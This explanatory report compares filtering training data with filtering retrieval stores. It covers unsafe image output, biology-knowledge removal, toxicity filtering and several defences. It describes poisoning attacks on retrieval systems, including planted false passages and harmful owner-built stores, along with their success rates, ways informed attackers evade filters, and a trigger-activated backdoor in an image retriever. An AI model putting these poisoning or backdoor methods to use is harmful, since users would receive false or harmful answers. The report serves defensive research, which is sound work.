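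| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe training pictures | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Three other classifiers, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma 2 and the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker, gave different unsafe rates for the same pictures. For the model trained without flagged pictures, the rates from all four classifiers ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. But all four gave that model the lowest rate of the full-size models, and gave higher rates to the models trained with 1.2% and 5% unsafe pictures.

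On harmless prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe whichever dataset the model had learned from. On adversarial prompts, removing the original 1.2% lowered the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%. Filtering had little effect on image quality, with an FID of 28.1 for the filtered dataset and 27.9 for the original.

### Why the share matters more than the number

The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output in a dataset of 7.9 million and 26.2% in a dataset of 1 million. When the researchers kept the share of unsafe pictures at 1.2% and cut the dataset from 7.9 million to 1 million, the rate of unsafe output hardly changed. The model trained on only 100,000 pictures did worse, perhaps because its data lacked variety.

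Every model processed 25.6 million pictures during training, counting repeats. About 310,000 of those were unsafe when the unsafe share was 1.2%, and about 2.5 million when it was 9.6%. Either the higher share or the larger number of unsafe pictures could therefore explain the result. To separate the two, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model with a share of 0.6% for twice as long. Its rate of unsafe output barely rose, from 18.4% after normal training to 18.8% after the extra training. Doubling the share to 1.2% without extra training raised the rate by 1.6 percentage points. This suggests that the share explains the result, rather than the number of unsafe pictures, although the researchers tested longer training on only one model.

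The kind of unsafe picture also matters. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the flagged pictures, but raising the unsafe share from zero to 9.6% increased unsafe output in that category by only 0.8 points. Output showing nudity rose by 2.4 points and violence by 2.1. A developer who can check only some categories carefully would gain more from checking for nudity and violence.

### The harm that remained

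The model trained without flagged pictures still produced unsafe ones for 16.6% of prompts. In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues traced these to the text encoder, which had learned from its own web data. When they replaced it with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to lose unsafe associations, the rate fell to 9.6%. With ordinary CLIP it was 14.7%, so most of the improvement came from SafeCLIP's safety training.

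In their revised version, the researchers no longer treat the encoder as the main explanation. They identified the direction in the encoder's vectors that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones and removed it, but the rate did not fall. They also checked whether unsafe pictures that LlavaGuard had missed could be responsible. Keeping only pictures that all four classifiers classified as safe discarded another 14.7% of the training pictures but lowered the rate only to 13.6%. Training on 1.5 million filtered photographs from the web, instead of synthetic pictures, raised the rate to 23.1%.

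Friedrich and colleagues now suspect that the generator can combine harmless things it has learned into an unsafe picture. A model that can draw people, knives and red liquid may be able to draw a stabbing without an example of one. If so, filtering the training set or the retrieval database cannot remove this ability without also removing much that users want.

Later training can also undo some of the benefit. The researchers fine-tuned every model, training it a little further on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labelled safe. Unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the filtered model and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the model trained on the original data. Filtering's advantage shrank from 4 percentage points to 1.3. One possible reason is that the models' pictures became more realistic, so the classifiers recognised more of them as unsafe.

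### Removing dangerous biology from a language model's training

Text filtering has achieved more lasting results with specialised knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology documents that could help someone develop a weapon, then trained language models from scratch on the rest. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, so the developer cannot rely on checking prompts and answers.

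Their filter began with a list of about 6,200 technical terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks. The strong version of the filter removed all the others, 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In the weaker version, a classifier reviewed the suspect documents in the final phase, which lowered the share removed there to 5%.

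Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested each one on four-choice questions about related but less dangerous biology, where guessing would score 25%. In one test the model was given all four answers together, and in the other it rated each answer separately, which made it harder to guess by comparing them.

| Training data | Answers together | Answers rated separately | General knowledge and reasoning |
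|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated each answer separately. Their average score on four general tests hardly changed, although those tests could miss losses in narrower subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

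The attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so a determined group could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think finding suitable text would be the greater obstacle. The text they used was fairly harmless and came from a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to create.

Fine-tuning on harmless data therefore eroded most of the filter's benefit in the image experiment but none of it in this one. O'Brien and colleagues offer a possible explanation when they discuss why filtering has worked poorly against toxic language. They suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, and badly for general tendencies such as rudeness. A model can't easily infer a technical fact from unrelated text, but it may be able to draw a fight without having trained on unsafe pictures.

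Evidence from other models supports the first half of this explanation. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. After they removed whole medical documents, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. When they instead removed individual medical words and phrases, that fraction fell to less than 1/7,000. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

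Developers can also train a model to predict unwanted text badly while it learns from filtered data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this with medical text in *DETER*. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, their model with 1 billion weights needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one protected by filtering alone.

Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins.

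### When the missing information comes back

A model can use a fact it reads even if it never learned that fact in training, so retrieval can supply what training-data filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they received the abstract along with the question.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering. But none of their defences, alone or combined, held when the researchers fine-tuned the model and also gave it the abstract. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a way to confine unwanted knowledge to one part of a model during training and then delete that part. It predicts that this method will have the same weakness when someone supplies the information in a prompt.

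O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document can read it without the model's help. This limits the harm the model adds when the document states the answer plainly, but a model could still help a reader who does not understand the document.

### Ten missed pictures in training and in a store

Suppose a collection of a million pictures contains 1,000 unsafe ones, and a filter removes 99% of them. Ten unsafe pictures remain, and their effect depends on how the model uses the collection.

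If the collection is training data, the unsafe share falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve to their results that gives a rough idea of the effect:

unsafe output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

Here p is the percentage of training pictures that are unsafe. The curve gives 17.2% unsafe output before filtering and 16.6% after. The ten missed pictures add about three unsafe pictures in every 100,000. Both values of p are far below any that the researchers tested apart from zero, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the ten pictures are probably too rare to have much influence.

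If the collection is a store, the effect depends on how often requests fetch each of the ten. Let r₁ be the share of requests that fetch the first missed picture, r₂ the share that fetch the second, and so on. The share of requests that fetch at least one is at most

r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀

These shares may all be zero, but someone who keeps asking for the scene in one of the pictures may fetch it every time.

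Adding a million landscapes to a training set of a million pictures would halve the unsafe share, but adding them to a retrieval database would not affect a request for a picture of a beating, because none of them would be among the nearest pictures.

Filtering can even bring a missed picture to the top of the ranking. Suppose the store holds 20 frames of the same beating, the retriever fetches three pictures per request, and the filter catches every frame except the one ranked 15th. A request for the scene then fetches that frame and two other pictures, so one of the three pictures the generator receives still shows the beating, even though the filter removed 95% of the frames.

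Even a small share of harmful training data can be unsafe. Rathi and Radford warn that models that learn efficiently may pick up a capability from a few mislabelled examples. Ten documents with exact instructions could matter more than ten violent pictures, especially if the same facts appear nowhere else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether larger models need more thorough filtering and whether they can develop unsafe abilities from data that has passed a filter.

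### The price of a stricter filter

A stricter filter catches more harmful items but also removes more harmless ones. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind measured this tradeoff in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion weights on web text, after removing all documents whose Perspective API toxicity score exceeded a threshold. The last two columns show how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic.

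| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Even the mildest filter lowered the rate on non-toxic prompts by 16 points, while replacing RETRO's full store with Wikipedia lowered its rate by 5 points. The models differ, but a larger effect is plausible because filtering the training data also changed the model's weights.

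About 0.6% of the documents scored at least 0.5, the usual cut-off for toxic text. The strictest filter removed 78% of all documents, so nearly everything it removed scored below that cut-off. The resulting model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

After filtering, the model was worse at predicting text about women than text about men, although the unfiltered model had handled both about equally well. Its predictions also worsened more for African-American English than for white speakers' English, and more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans. Perspective API gives higher scores to text that mentions certain groups, even when the text is harmless, so the filter removed too much of it.

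The same errors made the remaining toxicity look worse than it was. Among the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". After strong filtering, human raters found that most of the continuations with very high scores were not toxic.

Welbl and colleagues also tried filtering the output. They had the unfiltered model generate up to four continuations and used one that a separate classifier rated as harmless. This lowered the rates to 31% on toxic prompts and 5% on non-toxic ones, which was better than the strictest training-data filter and required no retraining. Combining the two filters reduced the rates to 8% and 1%.

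Rathi and Radford's method can save more harmless text by removing words and phrases instead of whole documents. Among models with equally little medical knowledge, those trained on data filtered this way had more knowledge of biology than those trained on data with whole documents removed. Saving harmless text could be harder where harmful and useful knowledge overlap almost completely, as they do in cybersecurity.

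### Is filtering the store cheaper?

A developer has to label the items whether they filter the training data or the retrieval database, and labelling can take more compute than training. Friedrich and colleagues used about 370 GPU-hours to label their pictures with LlavaGuard. Their first 21 training runs took about 2,581 GPU-hours in total, or 123 each on average, so labelling took three times as much compute as training one of these small generators. Filtering the same pictures in a retrieval database would still have required the labels, so it would have saved only about a quarter of the combined GPU-hours.

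O'Brien and colleagues trained a much larger model, and creating and running their most thorough filter took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training. The difference was smaller in machine time. Filtering occupied 80 GPUs for a day and a half, or about 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with 15,600 for training. Avoiding one training run would still have saved more than four fifths of the total GPU-hours.

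An operator who deletes items from a store does not have to recalculate the vectors of the others. Even rebuilding the entire index would probably cost far less than retraining. O'Brien and colleagues put the cost of training at 8.32 × P × D operations, where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. An embedding model reads each token once, which takes about 2 × P × D. For an embedding model with 400 million weights and the same text, the ratio is

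(2 × 0.4 billion) / (8.32 × 6.86 billion) ≈ 1.4%

This estimate leaves out the cost of storing and searching the vectors. It also covers a one-time cost, whereas retrieval adds some cost to every request.

The two filters differ in more than their initial cost.

| | Filtering the store | Filtering the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a harmful item later | The operator deletes it, and the next request can no longer fetch it | The developer retrains the model, or suppresses the knowledge in a way that fine-tuning may undo |
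| The filter removed a harmless item | The operator puts it back | The developer retrains or fine-tunes the model, or supplies the item through a store |
| Who can undo the filter | Anyone who can change the store or add text to the prompt | Anyone who has the weights, suitable text and the means to fine-tune |
| What stays in the weights | Everything the model learned in training | Anything the filter missed, and anything the model can work out from the rest |

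The 2022 claim about cost is therefore strongest for a finished model whose store needs correcting. The operator can fix a mistake in minutes, while retraining O'Brien and colleagues' model would take about five days on 128 GPUs. Many operators also use another company's model and could not retrain it. But a developer who is about to train a new model anyway has already budgeted for the training run, so filtering adds only the cost of the filter.

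Filtering the store takes fewer resources than filtering training data, but it also protects less if the weights are public. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to a different store immediately, with no training. To undo a training-data filter, they have to collect the missing text and fine-tune the model, or find a document that answers the question. On a hosted service, users can't change the weights or the operator's store, but many can still paste text into the prompt.

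### When each filter needs the other

Filtering the store can be enough when the harmful material exists only there, as with a company's confidential files or a report published after training. The operator also needs to filter the training data when the model could produce the same harm from memory, which is likely for common kinds of violence or abuse and for dangerous facts that appear in many public documents.

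A developer who filters the training data also needs to filter the store or the retrieved documents if the model can look up what it did not learn. The open-book test shows this most clearly for technical knowledge. If the store contains the papers that were removed from the training data, much of the benefit of removing them disappears.

Filtering both the training data and the database might also solve a problem that neither filter solves alone. An and colleagues found that harmless documents can lead a model to add dangerous details from its weights. A model that never learned those details could not add them, and a filtered database would not supply them. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with a model trained on filtered data.

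The combination could also make strict training-data filtering hinder legitimate users less. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dual-use knowledge, then connect it to a database of that knowledge only for users it trusts. A vaccine researcher, for example, could use papers that an anonymous user could not. The company could correct the database or withdraw access without retraining the model, but it would have to keep the weights private and decide whom to trust.

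## Planting text in a document store

A company that opens a specialised store to trusted users also has to control who can add to it, because an outsider can slip a few passages into a well-kept store so that its users get false or harmful answers. Filtering might prevent this, but only if it can detect a handful of planted passages among millions of others. It cannot stop people from filling their own store with harmful text to make a language model help with requests it would otherwise refuse, because they can leave the filter out.

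### A store stocked by its owner

BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, built a store of the first kind. They had a language model write an article in response to each of 520 harmful requests, cut the articles into 1,796 passages and mixed these with all of English Wikipedia. They then tested whether six retrievers could find the harmful passages and whether they could answer ordinary questions from Wikipedia.

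| Retriever | Harmful requests: matching passage ranked first | Harmful requests: any harmful passage ranked first | Ordinary questions: passage with the answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 16% | 43% | 45% |
| Contriever | 50% | 91% | 41% |
| Promptriever | 49% | 99% | 50% |
| BGE-en-icl | 53% | 94% | 63% |
| NV-Embed | 59% | 98% | 60% |
| LLM2Vec | 61% | 99% | 51% |

Retrievers that were better at ordinary questions were generally better at harmful ones too. Two of them, LLM2Vec and Promptriever, are built on safety-trained language models, but this made little difference. A retriever only ranks passages by similarity, a task that has no equivalent of refusing.

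The researchers then gave three chat models up to ten passages found by NV-Embed. All three gave harmful answers more often than they did without the passages. When Llama-3-8B received ten passages, Llama Guard flagged 67% of its answers. In An and colleagues' test, which used ordinary Wikipedia as the store, the same model gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of the questions. The two tests used different questions and judges, but the gap is so wide that the harmful passages probably explain most of it.

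This supports the 2022 claim that a harmful database makes a harmful model, and suggests that most of the passages in such a database can be harmless. If Wikipedia came to about 20 million passages, as it did in An and colleagues' store, fewer than one passage in 10,000 was harmful. The owner only needs a passage for each harmful request. However, the chat models in this test received only harmful requests. A question about a mountain's height would presumably retrieve Wikipedia passages and get an ordinary answer, in which case the store makes the model harmful only when someone makes a harmful request.

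The experiment probably overstates how well a real collection would work, because its collection contained a passage written for every request. BehnamGhader and colleagues also warn that retrievers may favour text written by a language model.

An owner who uses a hosted model still faces the provider's checks on prompts and answers.

### Five false passages among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how much damage an attacker could do by adding a few passages to a document store, without controlling the retriever or the language model. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer to it, for instance that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and adds five passages to the store. The attacker might do this by editing Wikipedia, publishing a web page that the operator will collect, or working for the company that owns the store. The researchers cite an earlier estimate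 that malicious edits could reach at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

A planted passage has to meet two conditions. The retriever must rank it among the k passages nearest to the question, and the language model must give the wanted answer after reading it. The attack success rate combines the two. For M questions Q₁ to Q_M with wanted answers R₁ to R_M, it is

success rate = (1/M) · Σ 1[ answer(Q_i, k passages retrieved from D ∪ Γ) = R_i ]

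Here D is the original store, Γ is the set of planted passages, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Planted text must both be retrieved and support the answer the attacker wants. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, texts that took nearly every retrieved place but did not support that answer succeeded for 1% to 3% of questions. Texts that were never retrieved succeeded for 2%. Plain false statements, not adapted to the retriever, succeeded for 69% of these questions and for all questions in a second set, HotpotQA. An attacker may therefore need little technical skill, and honest mistakes in a store could do similar damage.

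The full attack succeeded for about nine questions in ten or more, in stores of up to 8.8 million passages.

| Question set | Passages in the store | Retrieved passages that were planted | Success rate across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million, from Wikipedia | 96% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million, from Wikipedia | 100% | 93–99% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million, from the web | 89% | 89–96% |

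The eight models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, two sizes of Llama 2 and three sizes of Vicuna. The attacker could not see the store's contents or query the retriever or the language model. Knowing the retriever's weights made little difference. An automatic check counted an attack as a success if the model's response contained the answer the attacker wanted. When the researchers checked some responses themselves, they found similar rates, for example 92% instead of 97% for GPT-4 on Natural Questions.

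The systems retrieved five passages per question, and the attacker planted five, so the models received almost nothing else and had little chance to detect a conflict between sources. All eight models are now old, and the questions had short factual answers.

The attacker also had to know each question in advance. Many later attacks are designed to work without this knowledge. Xu and colleagues surveyed research on the security of retrieval systems up to April 2026. They found that 31 of the 64 attack papers describe attacks on a range of future questions or on stored records the attacker does not yet know. Only two of the 56 defence papers address these broader attacks.

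### One passage per question

An operator might notice five new passages on the same subject more easily than one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore introduced CorruptRAG, an attack limited to one passage per question. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) developed another attack with the same limit and compared it with earlier ones. Despite the name, the planted passages are false rather than toxic.

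| Question set | Clean passages in the store | PoisonedRAG, one passage | CorruptRAG, better version | ToxicRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 30–46% | 73–77% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 22–46% | 55–63% | 74–80% |
| MS MARCO | 9,139 | 34–43% | 58–62% | 61–63% |

The ranges cover four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The content of a planted passage mattered more than its rank. On Natural Questions, a planted passage ranked first for 47% of questions with ToxicRAG and 90% with PoisonedRAG, but ToxicRAG succeeded about twice as often or more.

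These stores were so small that when the researchers planted one passage for each of 100 questions, the planted passages made up nearly half of the Natural Questions store. In a separate test on HotpotQA, they enlarged the store in steps to 100,000 clean passages, still far fewer than in the full collection, and found that ToxicRAG's success rate varied less than that of a simpler version of CorruptRAG.

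The success rates also varied between runs. Llama 3 gave the answer the attacker wanted for 88% of the Natural Questions in the main test, and for 71% in another run with apparently the same settings. One planted passage can clearly be enough to change an answer, but the exact success rate in a large store is unknown. Lu and colleagues did not test any defences.

### Why a toxicity filter misses these passages

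A toxicity filter detects insults, threats, slurs and similar language, but a planted passage can be a calm, grammatical statement that names the wrong chief executive or gives the wrong dose of a medicine. It reads like the true statement it replaces, so a classifier such as Perspective API is unlikely to give it a higher toxicity score. Removing every toxic sentence from a store could therefore leave all the planted passages in it.

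Filters that look for odd writing do no better. Language models can now write the planted text, and it is often more fluent than genuine web pages. Zou and colleagues found that neither detecting their passages by perplexity nor rewording the user's question before the search was an adequate defence. Xu and colleagues argue that many defences rely on planted text standing out, while recent attacks produce text that fits in with the rest of the store.

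A filter could look for false statements by comparing each passage with what a language model learned in training, but operators often add a document store precisely because that knowledge is out of date. Lewis and colleagues' model could name the political leaders of 2018 because it relied on a newer copy of Wikipedia. A filter that rejected every passage contradicting the model's training would have removed the passages it needed to name them.

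### Finding five passages among 20 million

Even a filter that could recognise planted passages would struggle to find them in a large store, because they are so rare. Suppose a store holds N passages, of which n are planted. The filter flags a share t of the planted passages and a share f of the clean ones. The share of flagged passages that are really planted is then

t · n / (t · n + f · (N − n))

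If a store holds 20 million passages, five of them planted, a filter that finds all five but also flags 1% of the clean passages will flag about 200,000 clean ones. Only about one flagged passage in 40,000 is then planted. If a person needed 30 seconds to check each one, the review would take nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. To reduce the false positives to five, the filter would have to flag only one clean passage in four million.

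If the operator skipped the review and deleted everything the filter flagged, a filter that flags surprising claims would mostly remove recent news and corrections, which are among the main reasons to have a store. Losing 1% of a store might be acceptable if the losses were spread evenly across it.

Checking only the retrieved passages avoids most of this problem. A planted passage that a question fetches is one of perhaps five candidates instead of one of 20 million. With the same 1% error rate, the filter would wrongly drop at least one of five clean passages for

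1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

of questions. The system could use the next passage in the ranking, and nobody would have to review anything.

Filtering passages as they are retrieved requires checks for every question. After four million questions with five passages each, the filter has made 20 million checks, as many as cleaning the whole store would have required. It can save and reuse its result for a passage only if that result does not depend on the question or on the other passages retrieved.

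### Controlling what enters the store

An operator can control where passages come from instead of judging whether they are true. Provenance controls record who supplied each passage, when, and whether that person had permission, and they reject or mark anything without an acceptable source. This could stop a stranger from adding a falsehood, however well written. The controls have to rely on the operator's own records, because anyone can falsely attribute a passage to a respected institution.

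Researchers have paid little attention to defending this stage. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues surveyed, 42 begin by tampering with the contents of the store, but only two of the 56 defence papers mainly add provenance controls. Of those two, D-RAG spreads the records and access rights over several parties, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to tie an answer to its evidence. A second survey, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), describes RAGRank, a softer method that lets the authority of a source influence the ranking.

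Neither survey gives success rates or costs for these methods. Xu and colleagues say that researchers have tested few defences of any type against an attacker who knows about them, and their examples don't include provenance controls. Such an attacker would probably try to plant text through a permitted source, for example by taking over an employee's account or editing a wiki that the operator trusts.

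A company can easily require a named author for each of its internal documents, but a store built from public web pages would lose much of its value if the operator accepted only pages with a verified author.

### Filtering what the retriever returns

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, check passages after retrieval, with up to three tests.

1. A second embedding model converts the 50 retrieved passages into new vectors. The system sorts them into three groups by similarity and keeps only the largest group.
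2. A quick comparison with the question looks for structural traces that known attacks leave in a passage.
3. A language model answers the question without any documents, then reads each passage separately. The system drops a passage if it strongly contradicts that answer and shows no sign of a genuine update. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

The default version uses the first two tests, which take about 12 milliseconds per question. Munir and colleagues tried it on 100 questions from each of the three sets, with five planted passages per question and GPT-3.5 as the language model.

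| Question set | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, TRIS | Correct answers, no attack | Correct answers, attack without filter | Correct answers, attack with TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 33% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 13% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 32% | 76% |

Retrieving 50 passages may already have weakened the attack, since Zou and colleagues retrieved only five and reached success rates of 89% to 98% on GPT-3.5. But TRIS's grouping becomes unreliable with few passages. When only five were retrieved, the attack succeeded for 85% to 93% of questions despite the filter, compared with 3% to 4% for ten or more.

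The second test accounted for most of the filter's effect, so the default version is vulnerable to an attacker who knows about it. Munir and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how TRIS works but not its exact settings. This attacker could avoid the traces, and nearly all the adapted passages still reached the top 50. On Natural Questions, the adapted attack succeeded for 45% of questions without a filter and 32% with the first two tests. Adding the third test lowered the rate to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but it took an extra 16 to 19 seconds per question. Few people would wait that long for an ordinary search, although a bank or a hospital might accept the delay for important questions.

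Attackers who knew the retriever's weights were harder to stop. Their success rate on Natural Questions fell from about 74% to 53% with the first two tests, and to 28% when the third was always on. The researchers did not test attackers who also knew the second embedding model or the filter's thresholds, but they expect such an attacker could make the first test useless.

The third test depends on information the language model learned in training. On ten questions about later events, the test was inconclusive and removed none of the 50 clean passages, while the other two tests caught all 30 planted ones. Facts that have changed since training are harder to handle, because the model may still give the old answer with high confidence.

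Munir and colleagues report that two older defences, TrustRAG and RobustRAG, did about as well as TRIS in some fair comparisons, though these used only 30 questions. RobustRAG has the language model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so one planted passage cannot affect the model's answers from the others. Munir and colleagues' simplified version of RobustRAG needed 31 to 36 model calls per question.

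RobustRAG is also one of the few defences tested against an informed attacker. It can guarantee some correct answers whatever the planted passages contain, if the attacker controls only a limited number of the passages retrieved. According to Xu and colleagues, the guarantee covered 69% to 71% of questions in a multiple-choice set and 31% to 38% when the model had to write its own answer. It would not help in Zou and colleagues' original test, where nearly all the retrieved passages were planted.

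### Training the retriever to avoid toxic text

Some outsiders plant abuse or hate speech instead of calm falsehoods, and open collections contain plenty of both without any attack. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *ShieldRAG*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), address toxic text in stores that nobody has curated. They train the retriever itself to judge safety as well as relevance. It ranks a passage d for a question q by

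score(q, d) = relevance(q, d) + λ · safety(d)

where λ sets how much safety counts. The retriever also discards any passage that it rates as too toxic, however relevant it may be.

Labelled toxic text is scarce, so a language model rewrites clean passages into toxic ones to train the retriever. Over several rounds, the retriever learns to recognise these passages and the language model learns to write subtler ones.

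The table shows four of the seven collections tested. An attack counts as successful if the answer is harmful or the planted text made the model refuse.

| Collection | Questions that fetched planted text (top five) | Successful attacks, Llama-3-8B | Successful attacks, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 87% → 0% | 83% → 1% | 19% → 0.5% |
| HotpotQA | 99% → 0% | 86% → 1% | 11% → 0% |
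| AdvBench | 84% → 2% | 65% → 2% | 8% → 0% |
| ToxiGen | 54% → 3% | 24% → 1% | 2% → 0.3% |

These reductions are much larger than the one RETRO got from a cleaner store. Many of the questions were harmless, so the harm came from the planted text and disappeared when that text was removed. ShieldRAG also restored accuracy on ordinary questions. Averaged over four collections of them, Llama-3-8B answered 42% correctly before the attack, 9% during it and 42% with the defence.

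The safety score does not depend on the question, so an operator could calculate it once per passage. Yang and colleagues found that their retriever was faster than a separate Llama-3-8B filter and about as effective as filters using the best commercial models they tried. Most of the work comes beforehand, when the operator has to train the retriever and then presumably recalculate the vectors for the whole store.

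ShieldRAG would do little against PoisonedRAG or ToxicRAG, since a false claim about a chief executive can be politely worded and so not toxic. The researchers also report no test against an attacker who knows the defence. They train the retriever against a language model that writes text meant to fool it, but a person with access to the finished retriever could look for wording that it still rates as safe.

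### Tracing a bad answer to its source

If a planted passage gets past every filter, the operator can still look for it after someone reports a bad answer. The operator needs to check only the passages retrieved for that question, since no others could have caused the error. Methods such as RAGForensics and RAGOrigin examine how highly each passage ranked, how relevant it was and how strongly it influenced the answer. Tran and colleagues describe tracing as largely diagnostic, since it starts only after something has gone wrong. A calmly worded false statement may mislead many people before anyone notices the error.

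Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, do part of this work before the model answers. Their method, TRACE, measures which words in the retrieved passages would influence the answer most. If the same influential words appear in several passages, TRACE flags a possible attack, and those words often reveal the answer the attacker wanted.

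The researchers compared TRACE with their own version of RAGForensics on three language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights. RAGForensics detected 85% to 99% of the attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. TRACE detected 95% to 100% in 1 to 9 seconds, but on a sensitive setting that presumably also raises more false alarms. On a more balanced setting, it detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of the questions that weren't attacked.

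If one question in 10,000 is under attack, TRACE will raise about 1,300 false alarms for every real attack, so Chen and colleagues recommend it only as a first screen before a more careful check. It does worse when honest sources agree, with a false alarm rate of 39% on 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer.

The researchers used only the standard PoisonedRAG attack, with five passages per question, and did not test an attacker who knew about TRACE. Such an attacker could plant a single passage, as in ToxicRAG, so that no words recur. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE cannot reliably detect attacks of this type.

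Once the operator has found the passage, they can delete it. If they also recorded who added it, they can check everything else from that contributor, including any false answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

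## Planting images in a generator's database

Deleting a planted passage repairs a document store only if the retriever that searches it works properly. Some image generators depend on a retriever trained by a third party, who can alter it to fetch the wrong pictures for certain prompts. The generator could then still produce the output the attacker wanted, even after the operator cleaned the whole database.

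### A database and a retriever from the same supplier

Fang, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental*, tested an attack called BadRDM on the generator that Blattmann and colleagues had built. They assume that a user who lacks the resources to collect and index millions of pictures downloads a ready-made database and its retriever from an attacker who has altered both. The user then connects them to an image generator that the attacker has not altered.

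The altered retriever contains a backdoor, a hidden fault that takes effect only when a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. The retriever normally fetches pictures that suit the prompt, but when the trigger is present it fetches pictures the attacker has chosen. The generator then bases its output on them, as it was trained to do, so someone who asks for an egg frying in a pan might get a tiger in a forest.

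The trigger can be an everyday phrase, so users may type it by accident. In tests with such phrases, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time. A supplier could presumably also put the trigger in a prompt template that comes with the download.

The researchers used 500,000 captioned pictures to alter the retriever. These pictures were separate from the databases the generator consulted, which are listed here with the main results.

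| | Prompts that name a class of object | Free-text prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Database | ImageNet photographs | 20 million crops from OpenImages |
| The attacker's pictures | Four, chosen from the database | Four, made with another generator and added |
| Success rate without the attack | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Success rate with the attack | 90.9% | 96.4% |
| FID on ordinary prompts (lower is better) | 20.7 → 19.1 | 22.1 → 21.6 |

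The success rates are averages over ten target classes and ten target descriptions. The researchers used an image classifier to check whether the output belonged to the target class, and a vision-language model to check whether it matched the target description. Three earlier methods of altering such models, which the researchers adapted for comparison, succeeded 52% to 69% of the time.

In the free-text test, only one in five million pictures in the database was planted. That was enough for the attack to work because the generator receives only four neighbours, and nearly 90% of the neighbours retrieved for prompts containing the trigger were planted. With a single planted picture, the attack still succeeded 89.6% of the time.

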